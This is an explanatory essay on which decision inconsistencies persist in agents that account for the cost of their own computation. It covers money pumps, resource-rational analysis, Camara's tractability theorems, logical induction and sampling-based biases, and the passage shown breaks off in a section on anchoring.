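# Which decision inconsistencies survive in agents that optimize their own computation

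## What is a decision inconsistency, and what does it mean to optimize one's own computation?

Decision theory describes a rational agent as one whose choices all fit a single utility function, which scores how good each outcome is for that agent, and a single assignment of probabilities. A decision inconsistency is a pattern of choices or probability judgments that no such pair can reproduce. People and AI systems both often produce these patterns. Some are mistakes, but others persist because the thinking needed to remove them would take more time and energy than removing them is worth.

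In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage gave the example of a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. Suppose a ticket costs 90 cents and pays $10 if the digit is a 7. The bettor doesn't know the digit, treats the ten possibilities as equally likely, values the ticket at $1 and buys it. This violates the rules of probability, which require assigning probability 1 to whatever follows logically from what a person knows. The digit follows from the definition of pi, so the probability of a 7 must be either 1 or 0. To comply, the bettor would have to compute the digit, which is a waste if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could make room for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?" The philosopher Ian Hacking replied the same year, and economists, psychologists and computer scientists have worked on the question since.

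### The axioms and how agents break them

The usual requirements on preference concern gambles, meaning outcomes with probabilities attached. There are four, which Abram Demski sets out in a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. In plain words:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
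- Continuity: if the agent ranks A above B and B above C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, whatever C is and however the coin is weighted.

An agent that satisfies all four axioms ranks gambles by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, the probabilities of mutually exclusive alternatives add, and logical certainties have probability 1. In 1954, Savage combined these probability rules with the rules for ranking gambles in subjective expected utility theory, the canonical theory of choice according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory*.

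Agents depart from it in some well-known ways:

- They prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is a cycle, and it breaks transitivity.
- They accept an operation with a 90 percent survival rate and refuse one with a 10 percent death rate, or they choose differently when the same options arrive in a different order.
- They become more likely to pick A over B when somebody adds a third option that they do not want.
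- They plan to wait an extra day for a larger payment next month, and when the month is up they take the smaller one at once, having learned nothing new.
- They judge two things together to be more probable than one of the two alone.

An agent can violate completeness, unlike the other axioms, simply by having no opinion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry, many philosophers hold that rationality does not require an opinion on everything. Most decision theorists require only that the agent could fill the gaps without violating the other axioms.

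### The money pump

The traditional argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is that they cost money. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives the example of a coffee drinker who prefers less sugar when they can't taste the difference. They can't distinguish one lump from two, or two from three, but they can distinguish one from three, and they like three better. So they prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Suppose the drinker starts with the one-lump cup and would pay more than a few pennies to swap any cup for one they prefer.

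1. A trader offers the three-lump cup in exchange for the one-lump cup and a penny. The drinker accepts.
2. The trader offers the two-lump cup for the three-lump cup and a penny. The drinker accepts.
3. The trader offers the one-lump cup for the two-lump cup and a penny. The drinker accepts.

The drinker now holds the original cup and is three pennies poorer, and the trader can start again. This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with a sure loss.

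The pump works only on a drinker who takes each offer as if it were the last. A drinker who knows that exactly three offers are coming can reason backwards. At the third offer, the drinker would pay to get back to one lump. Accepting the second offer therefore means ending with one lump and three pennies down, which the drinker likes less than stopping with three lumps and one penny down. So the drinker pays one penny for a preferred cup and then refuses further trades.

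Gustafsson repairs it by changing the order of the offers. The trader first asks for a penny to let the drinker keep the one-lump cup and make no more offers. If the drinker refuses, the trader will offer the two-lump cup for free, and if the drinker refuses that too, the three-lump cup. The drinker again reasons backwards. At the last offer, the drinker would take three lumps over one. The second offer is therefore a choice between two lumps and three, and the drinker would take two. Refusing to pay at the start would therefore lead to two lumps, which the drinker likes less than one lump minus a penny. So the drinker pays the penny to keep a cup they could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

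Whether a sequence of choices forms a cycle depends on how finely outcomes are described. If "one lump, when I might have kept it for nothing" is a different outcome from "one lump", no cycle exists. But if theorists may describe outcomes as finely as they like, every sequence of choices becomes consistent and the axioms exclude nothing. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. The definition of inconsistency then includes a judgment about what an agent may reasonably care about, and there seems to be no way to avoid this. Some cycles may also be acceptable, since Mongin, in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, discusses cyclical choices that are rationally defensible.

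The Dutch book is a parallel argument about probabilities. A bookmaker can get an agent to accept a set of bets that guarantees a net loss if and only if the agent's degrees of belief violate the probability axioms. The essay *There are no coherence theorems* points out that this result constrains beliefs but not preferences. This point is part of an ongoing dispute over whether advanced agents must satisfy the axioms.

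Both arguments assume that the agent can work out the consequences of its position without time or effort. Gustafsson requires the agent to know the whole set-up in advance, because losing to somebody who knows more isn't necessarily a sign of irrationality. Savage's bettor is a poor fit for this requirement, because the bettor lacks only the result of a calculation about pi, yet a seller who has done the calculation can sell the bettor nothing but losing tickets.

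### Putting a price on thought

An agent optimizes its own computation when it counts the thinking as part of the decision. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, state the objective for a single decision. Among all the procedures *h* that the agent is able to run, the resource-rational one maximizes

E[utility of the result of *h*] − E[cost of running *h*],

where E stands for the expected value. The cost is an opportunity cost: the time and attention that *h* ties up, priced at what they could have earned on other decisions. Compared with ordinary expected utility, the thing the agent optimizes has changed from an action to a way of arriving at actions. Nothing in the formula requires that the resulting actions satisfy the four axioms.

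In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proved that when each unit of time carries a fixed penalty, the best program runs the single procedure with the highest quality minus time penalty. They used a mail-sorting machine as their illustration. Suppose that such a machine earns 100 points for each correctly sorted letter. A quick address reader is right 90 percent of the time and takes one second, and a slow one is right 98 percent of the time and takes five. With a penalty of 3 points per second, the quick reader averages 87 points per letter and the slow one 83. With a penalty of 1 point per second, the slow reader does better, averaging 93 points to the quick reader's 89. The two are equal at 2 points per second. Now suppose that most of the quick reader's errors are sevens read as ones. When the penalty is above 2 points per second, the best machine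 has a bias, which is a systematic and predictable departure from what it would do if time carried no penalty. Switching to the slow reader to remove that bias would lower the machine's average score.

The same accounting works for one computation at a time. Deciding which computations to perform and when to stop is called metareasoning, and its basic quantity is the value of computation. Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015), in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, define it as the expected value of the best action after the computation has changed the agent's beliefs, minus the cost of computing. To find out whether thinking beats acting at once, subtract the value of the best action available now:

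net value = E[value of the best action after computing] − value of the best action now − cost.

Buying the pi ticket without knowing the digit is worth 10 cents on average. A bettor who knew the digit would buy only when it was a 7, gaining $9.10 one time in ten, or 91 cents on average. Knowing the digit is therefore worth 81 cents, and the bettor should compute it only if that costs less. A computation is valuable because it can change what the agent does. If the ticket cost one cent, the bettor would be just as uncertain about the digit, but knowing it would be worth only nine-tenths of a cent, because the bettor would save just one cent by skipping a losing ticket.

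The formula can give the wrong answer when it is applied separately to each step of a long calculation. Computing pi halfway to the digit an agent needs gives it no information about that digit, so an agent that evaluated each step separately would never begin, even with a million dollars at stake. Griffiths and colleagues avoid this by treating a whole sequence of elementary operations as one computation. The agent then has to compare sequences, which is a much larger problem.

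### From Simon to bounded optimality

The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" where deliberation takes more effort than it is worth. Herbert Simon turned this idea into a research programme. His *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) proposed including limits on computational capacity as constraints in the definition of rational choice. His best-known procedure is satisficing, or taking the first option that is good enough. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) describes a traveller who looks for a hotel under $150, within five miles of a conference, with three stars and a continental breakfast. The traveller passes over an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, then books a barely satisfactory one near the price limit. Because the search ends at the first acceptable room, a different listing order can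 change the booking. This is one of the inconsistencies listed above, though satisficing may still be a sensible way to book hotels.

Satisficing leaves open how good is good enough, and whether a different procedure would do better. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a more general target, "type II" rationality, which means maximizing expected utility while accounting for the resources that deliberation uses. Russell and Subramanian thought this still fell short. As they read Good, a type II agent finds the best possible deliberation for each decision. A type II chess program would examine exactly those lines of play that lead it to the best move before its time runs out. But working out which lines those are also takes time, and is often harder than choosing the move.

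Their remedy was to optimize over programs. Given a machine *M* and a set of environments with a probability for each, the value of a program is its average performance across those environments when *M* runs it, delays included. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that *M* can run has a higher value. Such a program exists in their chess example because a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected results under tournament conditions. They admitted that they were not ready to say which one, so a designer may know that a bounded-optimal program exists but have no means of finding it.

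Lieder and Griffiths applied the definition to people, treating the brain as the machine and the minds it could support as the programs. The newest full statement of this view is *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, a book by Lieder, Frederick Callaway and Griffiths. In a 2026 review of the book, Ramamoorthy describes the standard as using the best algorithm one's cognitive resources allow.

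If a psychologist may adjust the assumed penalties for computation and the list of available procedures until the model matches behaviour, almost any bias will turn out to be optimal. Lieder and Griffiths tell modellers to refine their assumptions when predictions fail, and they present the approach as a method for building models, not as a finished standard for grading people. The approach is more trustworthy when the penalties are fixed beforehand and people can fall short of the optimum, as they sometimes do. Lieder's *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality* reports that, in choices among several gambles, people were on average at most 88 percent as resource-rational as they could have been.

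Simon and Thorstad disagree about whether a good policy makes each choice it produces rational. Simon thought it roughly does, because he considered behaviour procedurally rational when appropriate deliberation produces it. Thorstad argues against this with a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Letting quick answers through may be the right general policy, since checking every one takes a lot of effort, but this answer is still wrong. Thorstad would judge the policy and the answer separately. This is more useful for studying inconsistency because it allows a choice to be a mistake even when the policy behind it is the best available.

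### Deciding how to decide

If choosing the best action takes computation, so does choosing the best procedure for choosing an action. In Thorstad's example, someone saving for retirement has to settle on an amount, but could first choose a way of thinking about the amount, and before that a way of choosing among ways of thinking. Each further step has the same justification as the one before. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, asks why economists should assume that agents choose procedures perfectly if they choose actions imperfectly because doing better takes more computation. In practice everybody stops somewhere, and Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, frames the problem as explaining what makes stopping rational.

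Lipman proved that the regress of deciding how to think can end. Suppose an agent can take either $100 or a bet that pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The agent understands these terms but may not know which payoff they imply. Lipman therefore lets the agent regard both cases as possible, including the one that is logically impossible, and treats computation as ruling out impossible cases. Savage's bettor fits the same model. The agent's options then include ways of computing. It may be unsure about those too, so the ways of resolving that doubt become further options. Lipman showed that if the set of options keeps growing this way, past every finite stage, it eventually includes every way of thinking about the set itself. The agent then takes whichever option looks best.

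This shows that the idea of an optimal procedure is not self-contradictory. It does less to show that the agent decides well, because "best" means best as the agent perceives it, and Lipman allows those perceptions to be totally inaccurate. Thorstad adds that an infinite tower of decision problems has little to do with any problem a limited agent faces.

The more common answer is that the agent does not solve the problem itself. A designer can choose the program before the machine is switched on. For people, Lieder and Griffiths attribute the solution to evolution, childhood development and learning, so a person facing a decision usually already has a simple rule to use. Lieder has some direct evidence for the role of learning: in three experiments, people who began by thinking too little learned to think more, and those who began by thinking too much learned to think less. But evolution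 and learning are also limited optimizers, and Lieder and Griffiths concede that the resulting rules will not be perfectly resource-rational.

A policy fixed in advance can be optimal only on average, over the situations that there was reason to expect when it was designed or learned. Russell and Subramanian include this average in their definition, and Lieder and Griffiths likewise take the expectation over environments, given the agent's information about them. The coffee drinker's cycle may therefore be part of an excellent policy. Suppose that noticing the cycle would take a penny's worth of attention at every purchase, and that one seller in a thousand runs the pump, taking three pennies each time. Ignoring the cycle then costs an average of three-thousandths of a penny per purchase and saves a penny's worth of attention. But those odds apply to sellers the drinker meets by chance. If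 traders learn about the cycle and seek out the drinker, every seller may be running the pump, and the drinker would then lose three pennies per purchase to save one penny's worth of attention.

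## Can an agent with limited computation be fully consistent?

An agent with limited computation almost certainly cannot be fully consistent, unless its goals happen to split into parts that hardly affect one another. The coffee drinker could have removed one cycle with very little attention, but removing every inconsistency takes far more work. As an agent holds more beliefs and faces more decisions, the work of making them all fit together seems to grow faster than any realistic supply of computing power.

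### The cost of coherent beliefs

Suppose an agent assigns probabilities to statements, including compound ones built with "and", "or" and "not". These probabilities are coherent if they all follow from a single probability distribution over the ways the world could be. This is easy to check for a few statements. If rain has probability 0.6 and wind 0.7, for example, "rain and wind" must have a probability between 0.3 and 0.6. But 300 basic statements can be true or false in 2^300 combinations, which is far too many to check one by one.

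There is probably no fast method for checking coherence in general, because the problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can verify in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. One example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the letters in a list of conditions such as "A or not B or C" can be set to true or false so that every condition holds. An agent that gives each condition on the list probability 1 is coherent exactly when such a setting exists, so a fast test for coherence would also be a fast test for satisfiability. Checking coherence is no harder than the rest of NP, because any coherent set of *n* probabilities can be reproduced by a weighted list of at most *n* + 1 possible worlds, which can be checked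 by adding up the weights. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method solves NP-complete problems, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

Consistency is even harder to achieve for beliefs about mathematics. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that no computable probability distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a sound theory, so no program could assign consistent probabilities to all of arithmetic, however long it ran.

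I. J. Good, who proposed type II rationality, used the term "dynamic probabilities" for estimates that an agent makes in limited time and may revise just by thinking longer. For example, a chess player might raise an estimate of the chance of winning from 60 to 80 percent after ten minutes' analysis, even though the position on the board has not changed. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald wrote in 1991 that such estimates "cannot obey the standard axioms of probability and utility theory". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which quotes them, explains that obeying the laws of probability itself takes computation, as Savage's bettor illustrated. Russell and Wefald left open how to revise the axioms for real agents, and there was still no satisfactory replacement in 2020.

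### Two choices that go wrong together

Choices are expensive to reconcile because one decision can change the value of another. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published a problem with two decisions, which people were to consider together:

- Take a sure gain of $240, or a 25 percent chance of gaining $1,000.
- Take a sure loss of $750, or a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000.

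Most people took the sure gain in the first choice and the gamble in the second. Together these give a 25 percent chance of ending $240 ahead and a 75 percent chance of ending $760 behind. The two rejected options together give a 25 percent chance of ending $250 ahead and a 75 percent chance of ending $750 behind, which is $10 better in either case.

This is choice bracketing, which means making related choices separately, as if each did not affect the value of the others. Whether it counts as a decision inconsistency depends on how we describe the outcomes, as with the coffee cups. No utility function that depends only on total money and increases with it can reproduce the popular answers. A function that scores the two payoffs separately and adds the scores can, and it satisfies all four axioms, but it doesn't treat a dollar from one decision as interchangeable with a dollar from the other.

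Anyone facing two decisions with two options each can avoid the mistake by writing out the four combinations, but 30 such decisions have more than a billion combinations.

### Camara's theorem

Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, asked whether any method can avoid that search. In the model, an agent faces *n* decisions at once, like an investor choosing among contracts on *n* assets. An outcome is a list of payoffs (x₁, …, xₙ), one from each decision, and the options are lotteries over such lists. The agent must be able to choose from any pair of lotteries and from any "product menu", in which each decision has its own short list of options and the agent may combine them freely. No budget limit links the decisions, so these menus are about as simple as large menus get.

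Camara calls a choice rule rational if it always maximizes the expected value of some continuous utility function. The function may be strange, and the agent need not calculate it. The agent's choices only have to be consistent with the axioms.

A choice rule is tractable if a computer program can carry it out in time that grows at most polynomially with the length of the menu's description. This standard is very generous, since it admits a program whose running time grows with the hundredth power of that length, which nobody could use in practice. It applies to the whole rule rather than to individual menus, because a program can store the right answers for any finite number of menus.

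The first theorem adds symmetry, which means that it makes no difference which decision a payoff comes from. If P ≠ NP, every choice rule that is rational, tractable and symmetric maximizes a utility function of the form

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ).

An agent with such a function can make each decision without considering the others, so it behaves exactly like a narrow bracketer. The reverse also holds on product menus. If the function is a sum of this kind and its values are easy to compute, maximizing it is tractable.

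This severely restricts the investor. Someone who cares only about total income has a utility function f(x₁ + … + xₙ), which splits into a sum only if f is a straight line, making the investor indifferent to risk. A risk-neutral investor would have avoided the mistake most people made with Tversky and Kahneman's paired gambles, because a 25 percent chance of $1,000 is worth $250 on average, more than the $240 alternative. But an investor who dislikes risk to total income cannot both keep that preference and maximize it on every menu in reasonable time. Such an investor could score each asset separately, as most people did with the gambles, or make choices that no utility function reproduces.

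The proof shows that an agent able to do better could solve problems that computer scientists believe to be hard. One of these is MAX 2-SAT. Given a list of two-part conditions, such as "A or not B", the task is to set each letter to true or false so that as many conditions as possible hold. Camara turns the list into a menu that works like a raffle. One condition is drawn at random. For each letter, the agent must take either a "true" or a "false" ticket, and the ticket wins if that setting satisfies the condition drawn. The agent can use only one prize, so two winning tickets are worth no more than one. Its chance of a prize equals the share of conditions that its settings satisfy, so an agent that always picked the best tickets would solve MAX 2-SAT. Camara builds a similar menu for every symmetric utility function that is not a sum, using either this problem or the matching one of satisfying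 as few conditions as possible.

Many decisions are not symmetric. Suppose a consumer is choosing a home, a winter coat and sunscreen. The value of the coat may not depend on the sunscreen, but the value of each depends on where the home is. The consumer can plan the coat and the sunscreen for each possible location, then use those plans to choose the location. Camara calls the general method dynamic choice bracketing. The agent considers decisions one at a time and makes each depend on only a few of those not yet made.

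The general theorem limits how interdependent an agent's decisions can be. It uses a graph in which each decision is a point, and a line joins two points unless the utility function splits into one part that ignores the first decision and another that ignores the second. Interdependence is measured by the graph's Hadwiger number, the largest number of points that can remain, each joined to every other, after deleting points and merging joined ones. Camara proves, under a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, that rational and tractable choice requires this number to grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions, so doubling the decisions may add only a fixed amount to it. The consumer easily meets this condition, however many products depend on location. In the symmetric case, either every pair of points is joined or none is, so the theorem again allows only narrow bracketing.

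### When consistency makes an agent worse off

An agent whose true objective is too complex to maximize could still be consistent by maximizing a simpler function instead. Camara shows that the agent can then do very badly by its true objective.

Suppose an investor values total income at its square root, so each extra dollar matters less than the last. There are 100 assets and 102 equally likely futures, and the investor must take one of two contracts for each asset. The "common" contract for every asset pays $1 in futures 101 and 102. The "separate" contract pays $1 in a single future, which is different for each asset. An investor who considers each asset alone takes the common contract every time, because it is twice as likely to pay. This investor gets $100 in two futures and nothing in the rest, for an expected value of 2 × 10 ÷ 102, or about 0.20. Taking all 100 separate contracts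 would give $1 in 100 of the futures, for an expected value of about 0.98. With 10,000 assets and 10,002 futures, an investor who considers each asset alone gets only about 2 percent of the available expected value.

Camara proves that every choice rule that is both tractable and rational has this problem for the square-root objective and many others. The share of the best achievable value that such a rule guarantees shrinks to zero as the number of decisions grows.

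The greedy algorithm, a simple method, does far better. It goes through the assets in order and at each one takes the contract that adds more to the value so far, as if all later assets would pay nothing. It takes the common contract for the first asset. For the second, another common contract would add only 2 × (√2 − 1) ÷ 102, because the investor already has a dollar in those futures, while a separate contract adds 1 ÷ 102. So it takes separate contracts for the other 99 and ends with 101 ÷ 102, the best possible result on this menu. In general, it guarantees at least half of the best achievable value, provided the objective never falls as payoffs rise and has diminishing returns.

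The greedy algorithm violates the continuity axiom because it gives earlier decisions absolute priority over later ones, but dropping that axiom would not restore consistency. A better method runs both the greedy algorithm and any tractable rational rule, then keeps whichever answer scores higher. It never does worse than the rational rule and keeps the greedy algorithm's guarantee of one half. But the utility function it seems to follow changes from menu to menu, so it can choose one lottery over another in one menu and reverse that choice in another.

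Camara calls this a trilemma. For many objectives, a choice rule can have any two of three properties, but not all three: tractability, consistency with the axioms and a guaranteed share of the best achievable value. This goes beyond accepting a bias to save time, as the mail-sorting machine did. Even with polynomial time to compute, this investor would lose most of the available value by insisting on consistency.

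### How firm are these results?

Camara's theorems depend on unproved conjectures. The theorem on narrow bracketing needs only P ≠ NP, which 88 percent of theoretical computer scientists believed in a 2018 poll that Camara cites. The trilemma assumes that satisfiability remains hard even for programs that receive a limited amount of precomputed help for each problem size. The theorem on dynamic bracketing assumes that, even with such help, the time needed to solve satisfiability grows exponentially. A proof of P ≠ NP would settle only the first of the three, while a fast algorithm for satisfiability would remove the support for all of them. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 31 August 2026) still assumes P ≠ NP, so the status of Camara's theorems has not changed.

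Liu also shows that a much smaller problem is hard. An investor with a single decision reads a company's disclosure and knows exactly how the company's condition and accounting rules produced it, but must still work out what it implies. Liu proves that no polynomial-time method always picks the best action, unless one action is best whatever the company's condition. The proof needs a weaker assumption than P ≠ NP, and the result holds even if only two disclosures are possible. If P ≠ NP, even an approximate polynomial-time method can't guarantee, after every disclosure, a better result than the investor could get by ignoring the disclosure. When the number of possible disclosures is limited, however, random sampling can efficiently come close to the best average result with high probability.

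Camara, in *Tractable Choice*, answers the objection that complexity theory puts too much weight on the worst case. The example is a program that solves 99 percent of problems in a minute and needs a year for the rest. An agent could stop the program after a minute and guess. That would be tractable and sensible, but not rational in the standard sense, which requires the best choice every time. This answer is right about full consistency. It also shows how little we can learn about practice from the theorems, which don't measure how often a sensible agent would be inconsistent or how much it would lose. An agent that never faces more than ten two-way decisions can check all 1,024 combinations.

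Another objection is that people are not the kind of computer the theory describes. Camara answers that the theorems require only that people cannot efficiently solve these hard problems. If somebody could make the choices that the theorems rule out, we could use that person to solve scheduling and routing problems that computer scientists have been unable to solve efficiently for decades.

Evidence of such limits may be hard to find in ordinary data. Echenique, Golovin and Wierman showed in 2011 that if any utility function can explain a finite record of a consumer's purchases, then one that is tractable to maximize can explain it too. On their account, computational limits don't further restrict what an economist could observe. Camara reaches a different conclusion about rules that must cover every menu of risky options, however long. The two results are compatible, since a program can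 memorize its answers to any finite set of menus. An agent can therefore answer a fixed list of test questions with perfect consistency and still violate the axioms on larger problems.

### What a limited agent can guarantee

If full consistency is out of reach, an agent might still ensure that nobody can profit from its inconsistencies without limit. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines such a standard for beliefs about mathematics. It treats the agent's probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30 percent. Each day, a slow proof-finding process adds theorems to a public list, and the agent announces new prices at which it must buy or sell. It trades with computer programs whose running time may grow only polynomially with the number of days.

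Suppose the agent prices one statement at 20 cents and another at 30 cents, and a proof then shows that at least one is true. A trader who had bought ten shares of each for $5 now holds shares worth at least $10, even if nobody ever proves which statement is true. If the agent kept those prices, the trader could repeat this forever. A trader exploits the agent if the trader's possible net worth is bounded below but not above, across every assignment of true and false that the theorems proved so far allow. An agent is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

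Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists. Their algorithm lists all the polynomial-time traders and merges them into one, limiting each trader's budget and giving less weight to traders later in the list. On day *n*, the algorithm searches for prices at which the merged trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, so that trader's total gain always stays below $1.

The resulting prices become fully coherent in the limit. Before then, the agent learns patterns that it cannot yet prove. If no efficient method predicts the distant digits of pi, it comes to assign a probability of about 10 percent to each claim that such a digit is a 7, as Savage's bettor did. But the prices need not be coherent on any particular day. Traders limited to polynomial time may still make a finite profit, and traders with more time may make an unlimited one. The finite profit can also be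 very large. The inequalities in the proof cap the winnings of the *k*th trader on the list, from day *k* onwards and with at most *b* dollars at risk, at 3 × 2^(*k*+*b*) dollars. For the fiftieth trader with at most $10 at risk, the cap is more than a billion billion dollars.

There is no general way to calculate how long coherence will take. If a program could calculate, for every provable statement, how soon its price would come within any given distance of $1, it could also be used to decide which statements are provable, and no program can do that. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm also does no metareasoning, so it can't put more effort into the questions that matter most.

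Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, set a similar standard for choices. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1. At every step it picks an option and estimates the reward. It also has a collection of hypotheses, which are simple programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent must meet two conditions:

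- Its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice, and the rewards in those tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

An auction can produce such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, and the highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and collects the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, apart from a small allowance that lets them try again occasionally. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it judges, and Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this extra time is unavoidable in all but trivial cases.

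The main protection against exploitation is a lower bound on average reward. If every decision includes an option that the agent can efficiently identify as giving at least some known reward, its long-run average reward will be at least the average of those known amounts. An agent that can always decline without loss will therefore lose nothing on average in the long run. This is weaker than the guarantee of logical induction, because it limits only the average loss, not the total. An agent that lost one unit at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would have lost 100 units by step 10,000 and would keep losing forever, yet its average loss would shrink to zero. The standard also covers only the reward at the current step, so the agent may still accept a trade that brings a gain now and a larger loss later.

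In return, the theory covers cases where even unlimited computation could not make an agent consistent. Suppose one option pays 0.5 for certain, and the other pays 1 if the agent's own program picks the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew the value of both options would know which one it was about to take, and would then prefer the other. Oesterheld and colleagues show that their agent learns to take the certain 0.5 almost every time.

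The theory gives no schedule for this learning either. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory can specify how an agent should best use ten hours on a particular computer for every problem it meets.

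## Which biases come from drawing only a few samples?

An agent that can't finish a long calculation can imagine a few cases instead. A driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel can't consider every possible pattern of traffic, but can picture one or two and take whichever route is faster in them. Each imagined case is a sample from the driver's beliefs, so likely cases come to mind more often than unlikely ones. As the number of samples grows, the share in which the bridge is faster approaches the probability the driver assigns to the bridge being faster. Statisticians use the same method to estimate sums they can't calculate exactly, often with hundreds or thousands of samples.

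An agent that stops sampling early makes errors, some of them predictable. An outcome with a 5 percent chance is missing from about 60 percent of sets of ten samples, so an agent that relies on ten samples will usually act as if it couldn't happen. Other errors depend on how the agent draws its samples and what it does with them. Psychologists have used sampling to explain why people switch between options at random, stay too close to a starting number, give extreme outcomes too much weight and report probabilities that don't add up.

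### One and done

Suppose each sample favours the better of two options with probability 0.7, and the agent takes the option that most samples favour. With three samples, it chooses correctly if all three favour the better option (34.3 percent of the time) or exactly two do (44.1 percent). It is therefore correct 78.4 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for one sample. The table shows how many correct choices the agent makes in 1,000 units of time, where a unit is the time needed to draw one sample.

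| Samples per choice | Correct choices | Correct per 1,000 units if acting takes 10 | Correct per 1,000 units if acting takes 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 50% | 50.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 70% | 63.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 60.3 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 55.8 | 8.0 |
| 11 | 92.2% | 43.9 | 8.3 |

If acting takes as long as drawing 10 samples, the agent does best with one sample, even though it will be wrong 30 percent of the time. If acting takes as long as drawing 100 samples, sampling adds little to the time each choice takes, and the agent does best with 11 samples.

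In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) did this calculation for tasks in which even the better option sometimes fails. If a bent coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, somebody who always bets on heads wins 70 percent of the bets. An agent that imagines one toss and bets on the result bets on heads only 70 percent of the time, so it wins just 58 percent (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If it imagines five tosses and bets on the majority result, it wins 63 percent.

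Vul and colleagues assumed that the agent doesn't know how bent the coin is and considers every degree equally likely. One sample then raises the average success rate from 50 to 67 percent, and unlimited samples would raise it only to 75. If a correct answer gains a point and a wrong one loses a point, one sample is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. Sometimes it's best to guess without sampling. If wrong answers lose no points, and a sample and an action each take one second, an agent can make 100 random guesses in 100 seconds and get about 50 right. If it draws a sample before each choice, it has time for only 50 choices, so it can't get more than 50 right.

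The result depends heavily on how long a sample takes. Vul and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that a trial in a laboratory task takes about 10 times as long as a sample, since a trial lasts a few seconds and considering a possibility may take a few hundred milliseconds. They called this speculation.

People often behave like the one-sample bettor. When one lever pays out more often than another, they tend to pull each lever roughly in proportion to how often it pays, which is called probability matching. Vul and colleagues estimated how many samples per choice would produce the participants' behaviour in 25 such experiments. The estimates tended to be higher in experiments with more money at stake, with a correlation of 0.61. An agent that draws more samples when the stakes are higher would produce this correlation, although the experiments also differed in many other ways.

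People's predictions vary in a similar way. When people are asked the total baking time of a cake that has been in the oven for 45 minutes, the typical answer is close to the best possible one, but individual answers vary about as widely as real baking times. In 2008 Mozer, Pashler and Homaei suggested that each person may instead remember only a couple of cakes, in which case the problem is a lack of knowledge and more thinking wouldn't help. The two explanations are hard to separate because people may also reuse their samples, which would make one person's guesses resemble each other, as limited knowledge would. Vul and colleagues favour reuse because two guesses from the same person become less alike the further apart they are made, whereas somebody who knew only two cakes should give similar answers even a month later. The guesses are also less alike in people with poorer working memory.

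An agent that draws fresh samples for each of several related choices can violate transitivity by accident. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, and with one sample the agent gets each of the three pairwise comparisons right with probability 0.7. Its choices will form a cycle 21 percent of the time. With five samples per comparison, that falls to 14 percent. A single wrong choice based on one sample is only an error. So is giving different answers to the same question on different days, since the beliefs behind the answers may be coherent.

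The agent could avoid cycles without thinking any harder by imagining one situation and ranking all three options in it, though the ranking might be wrong. People seem to do something similar when they learn to sort objects into two categories. Noah Goodman and colleagues studied how more than 100 people classified seven test objects, and the answers suggested that each person had settled on one or a few rules and applied them throughout. The rules differed from person to person, and only the average across people matched what a perfect reasoner would say.

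### Anchoring as a chain of adjustments

Vul and colleagues assumed that an agent can draw a sample straight from its beliefs. Often it can't, and has to work towards one from some starting point. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman, in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, used this to explain anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay too close to a number that the person has just considered. Somebody who is asked how long Mars takes to orbit the sun may begin with 365 days, and then:

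1. Consider a small random change, up or down.
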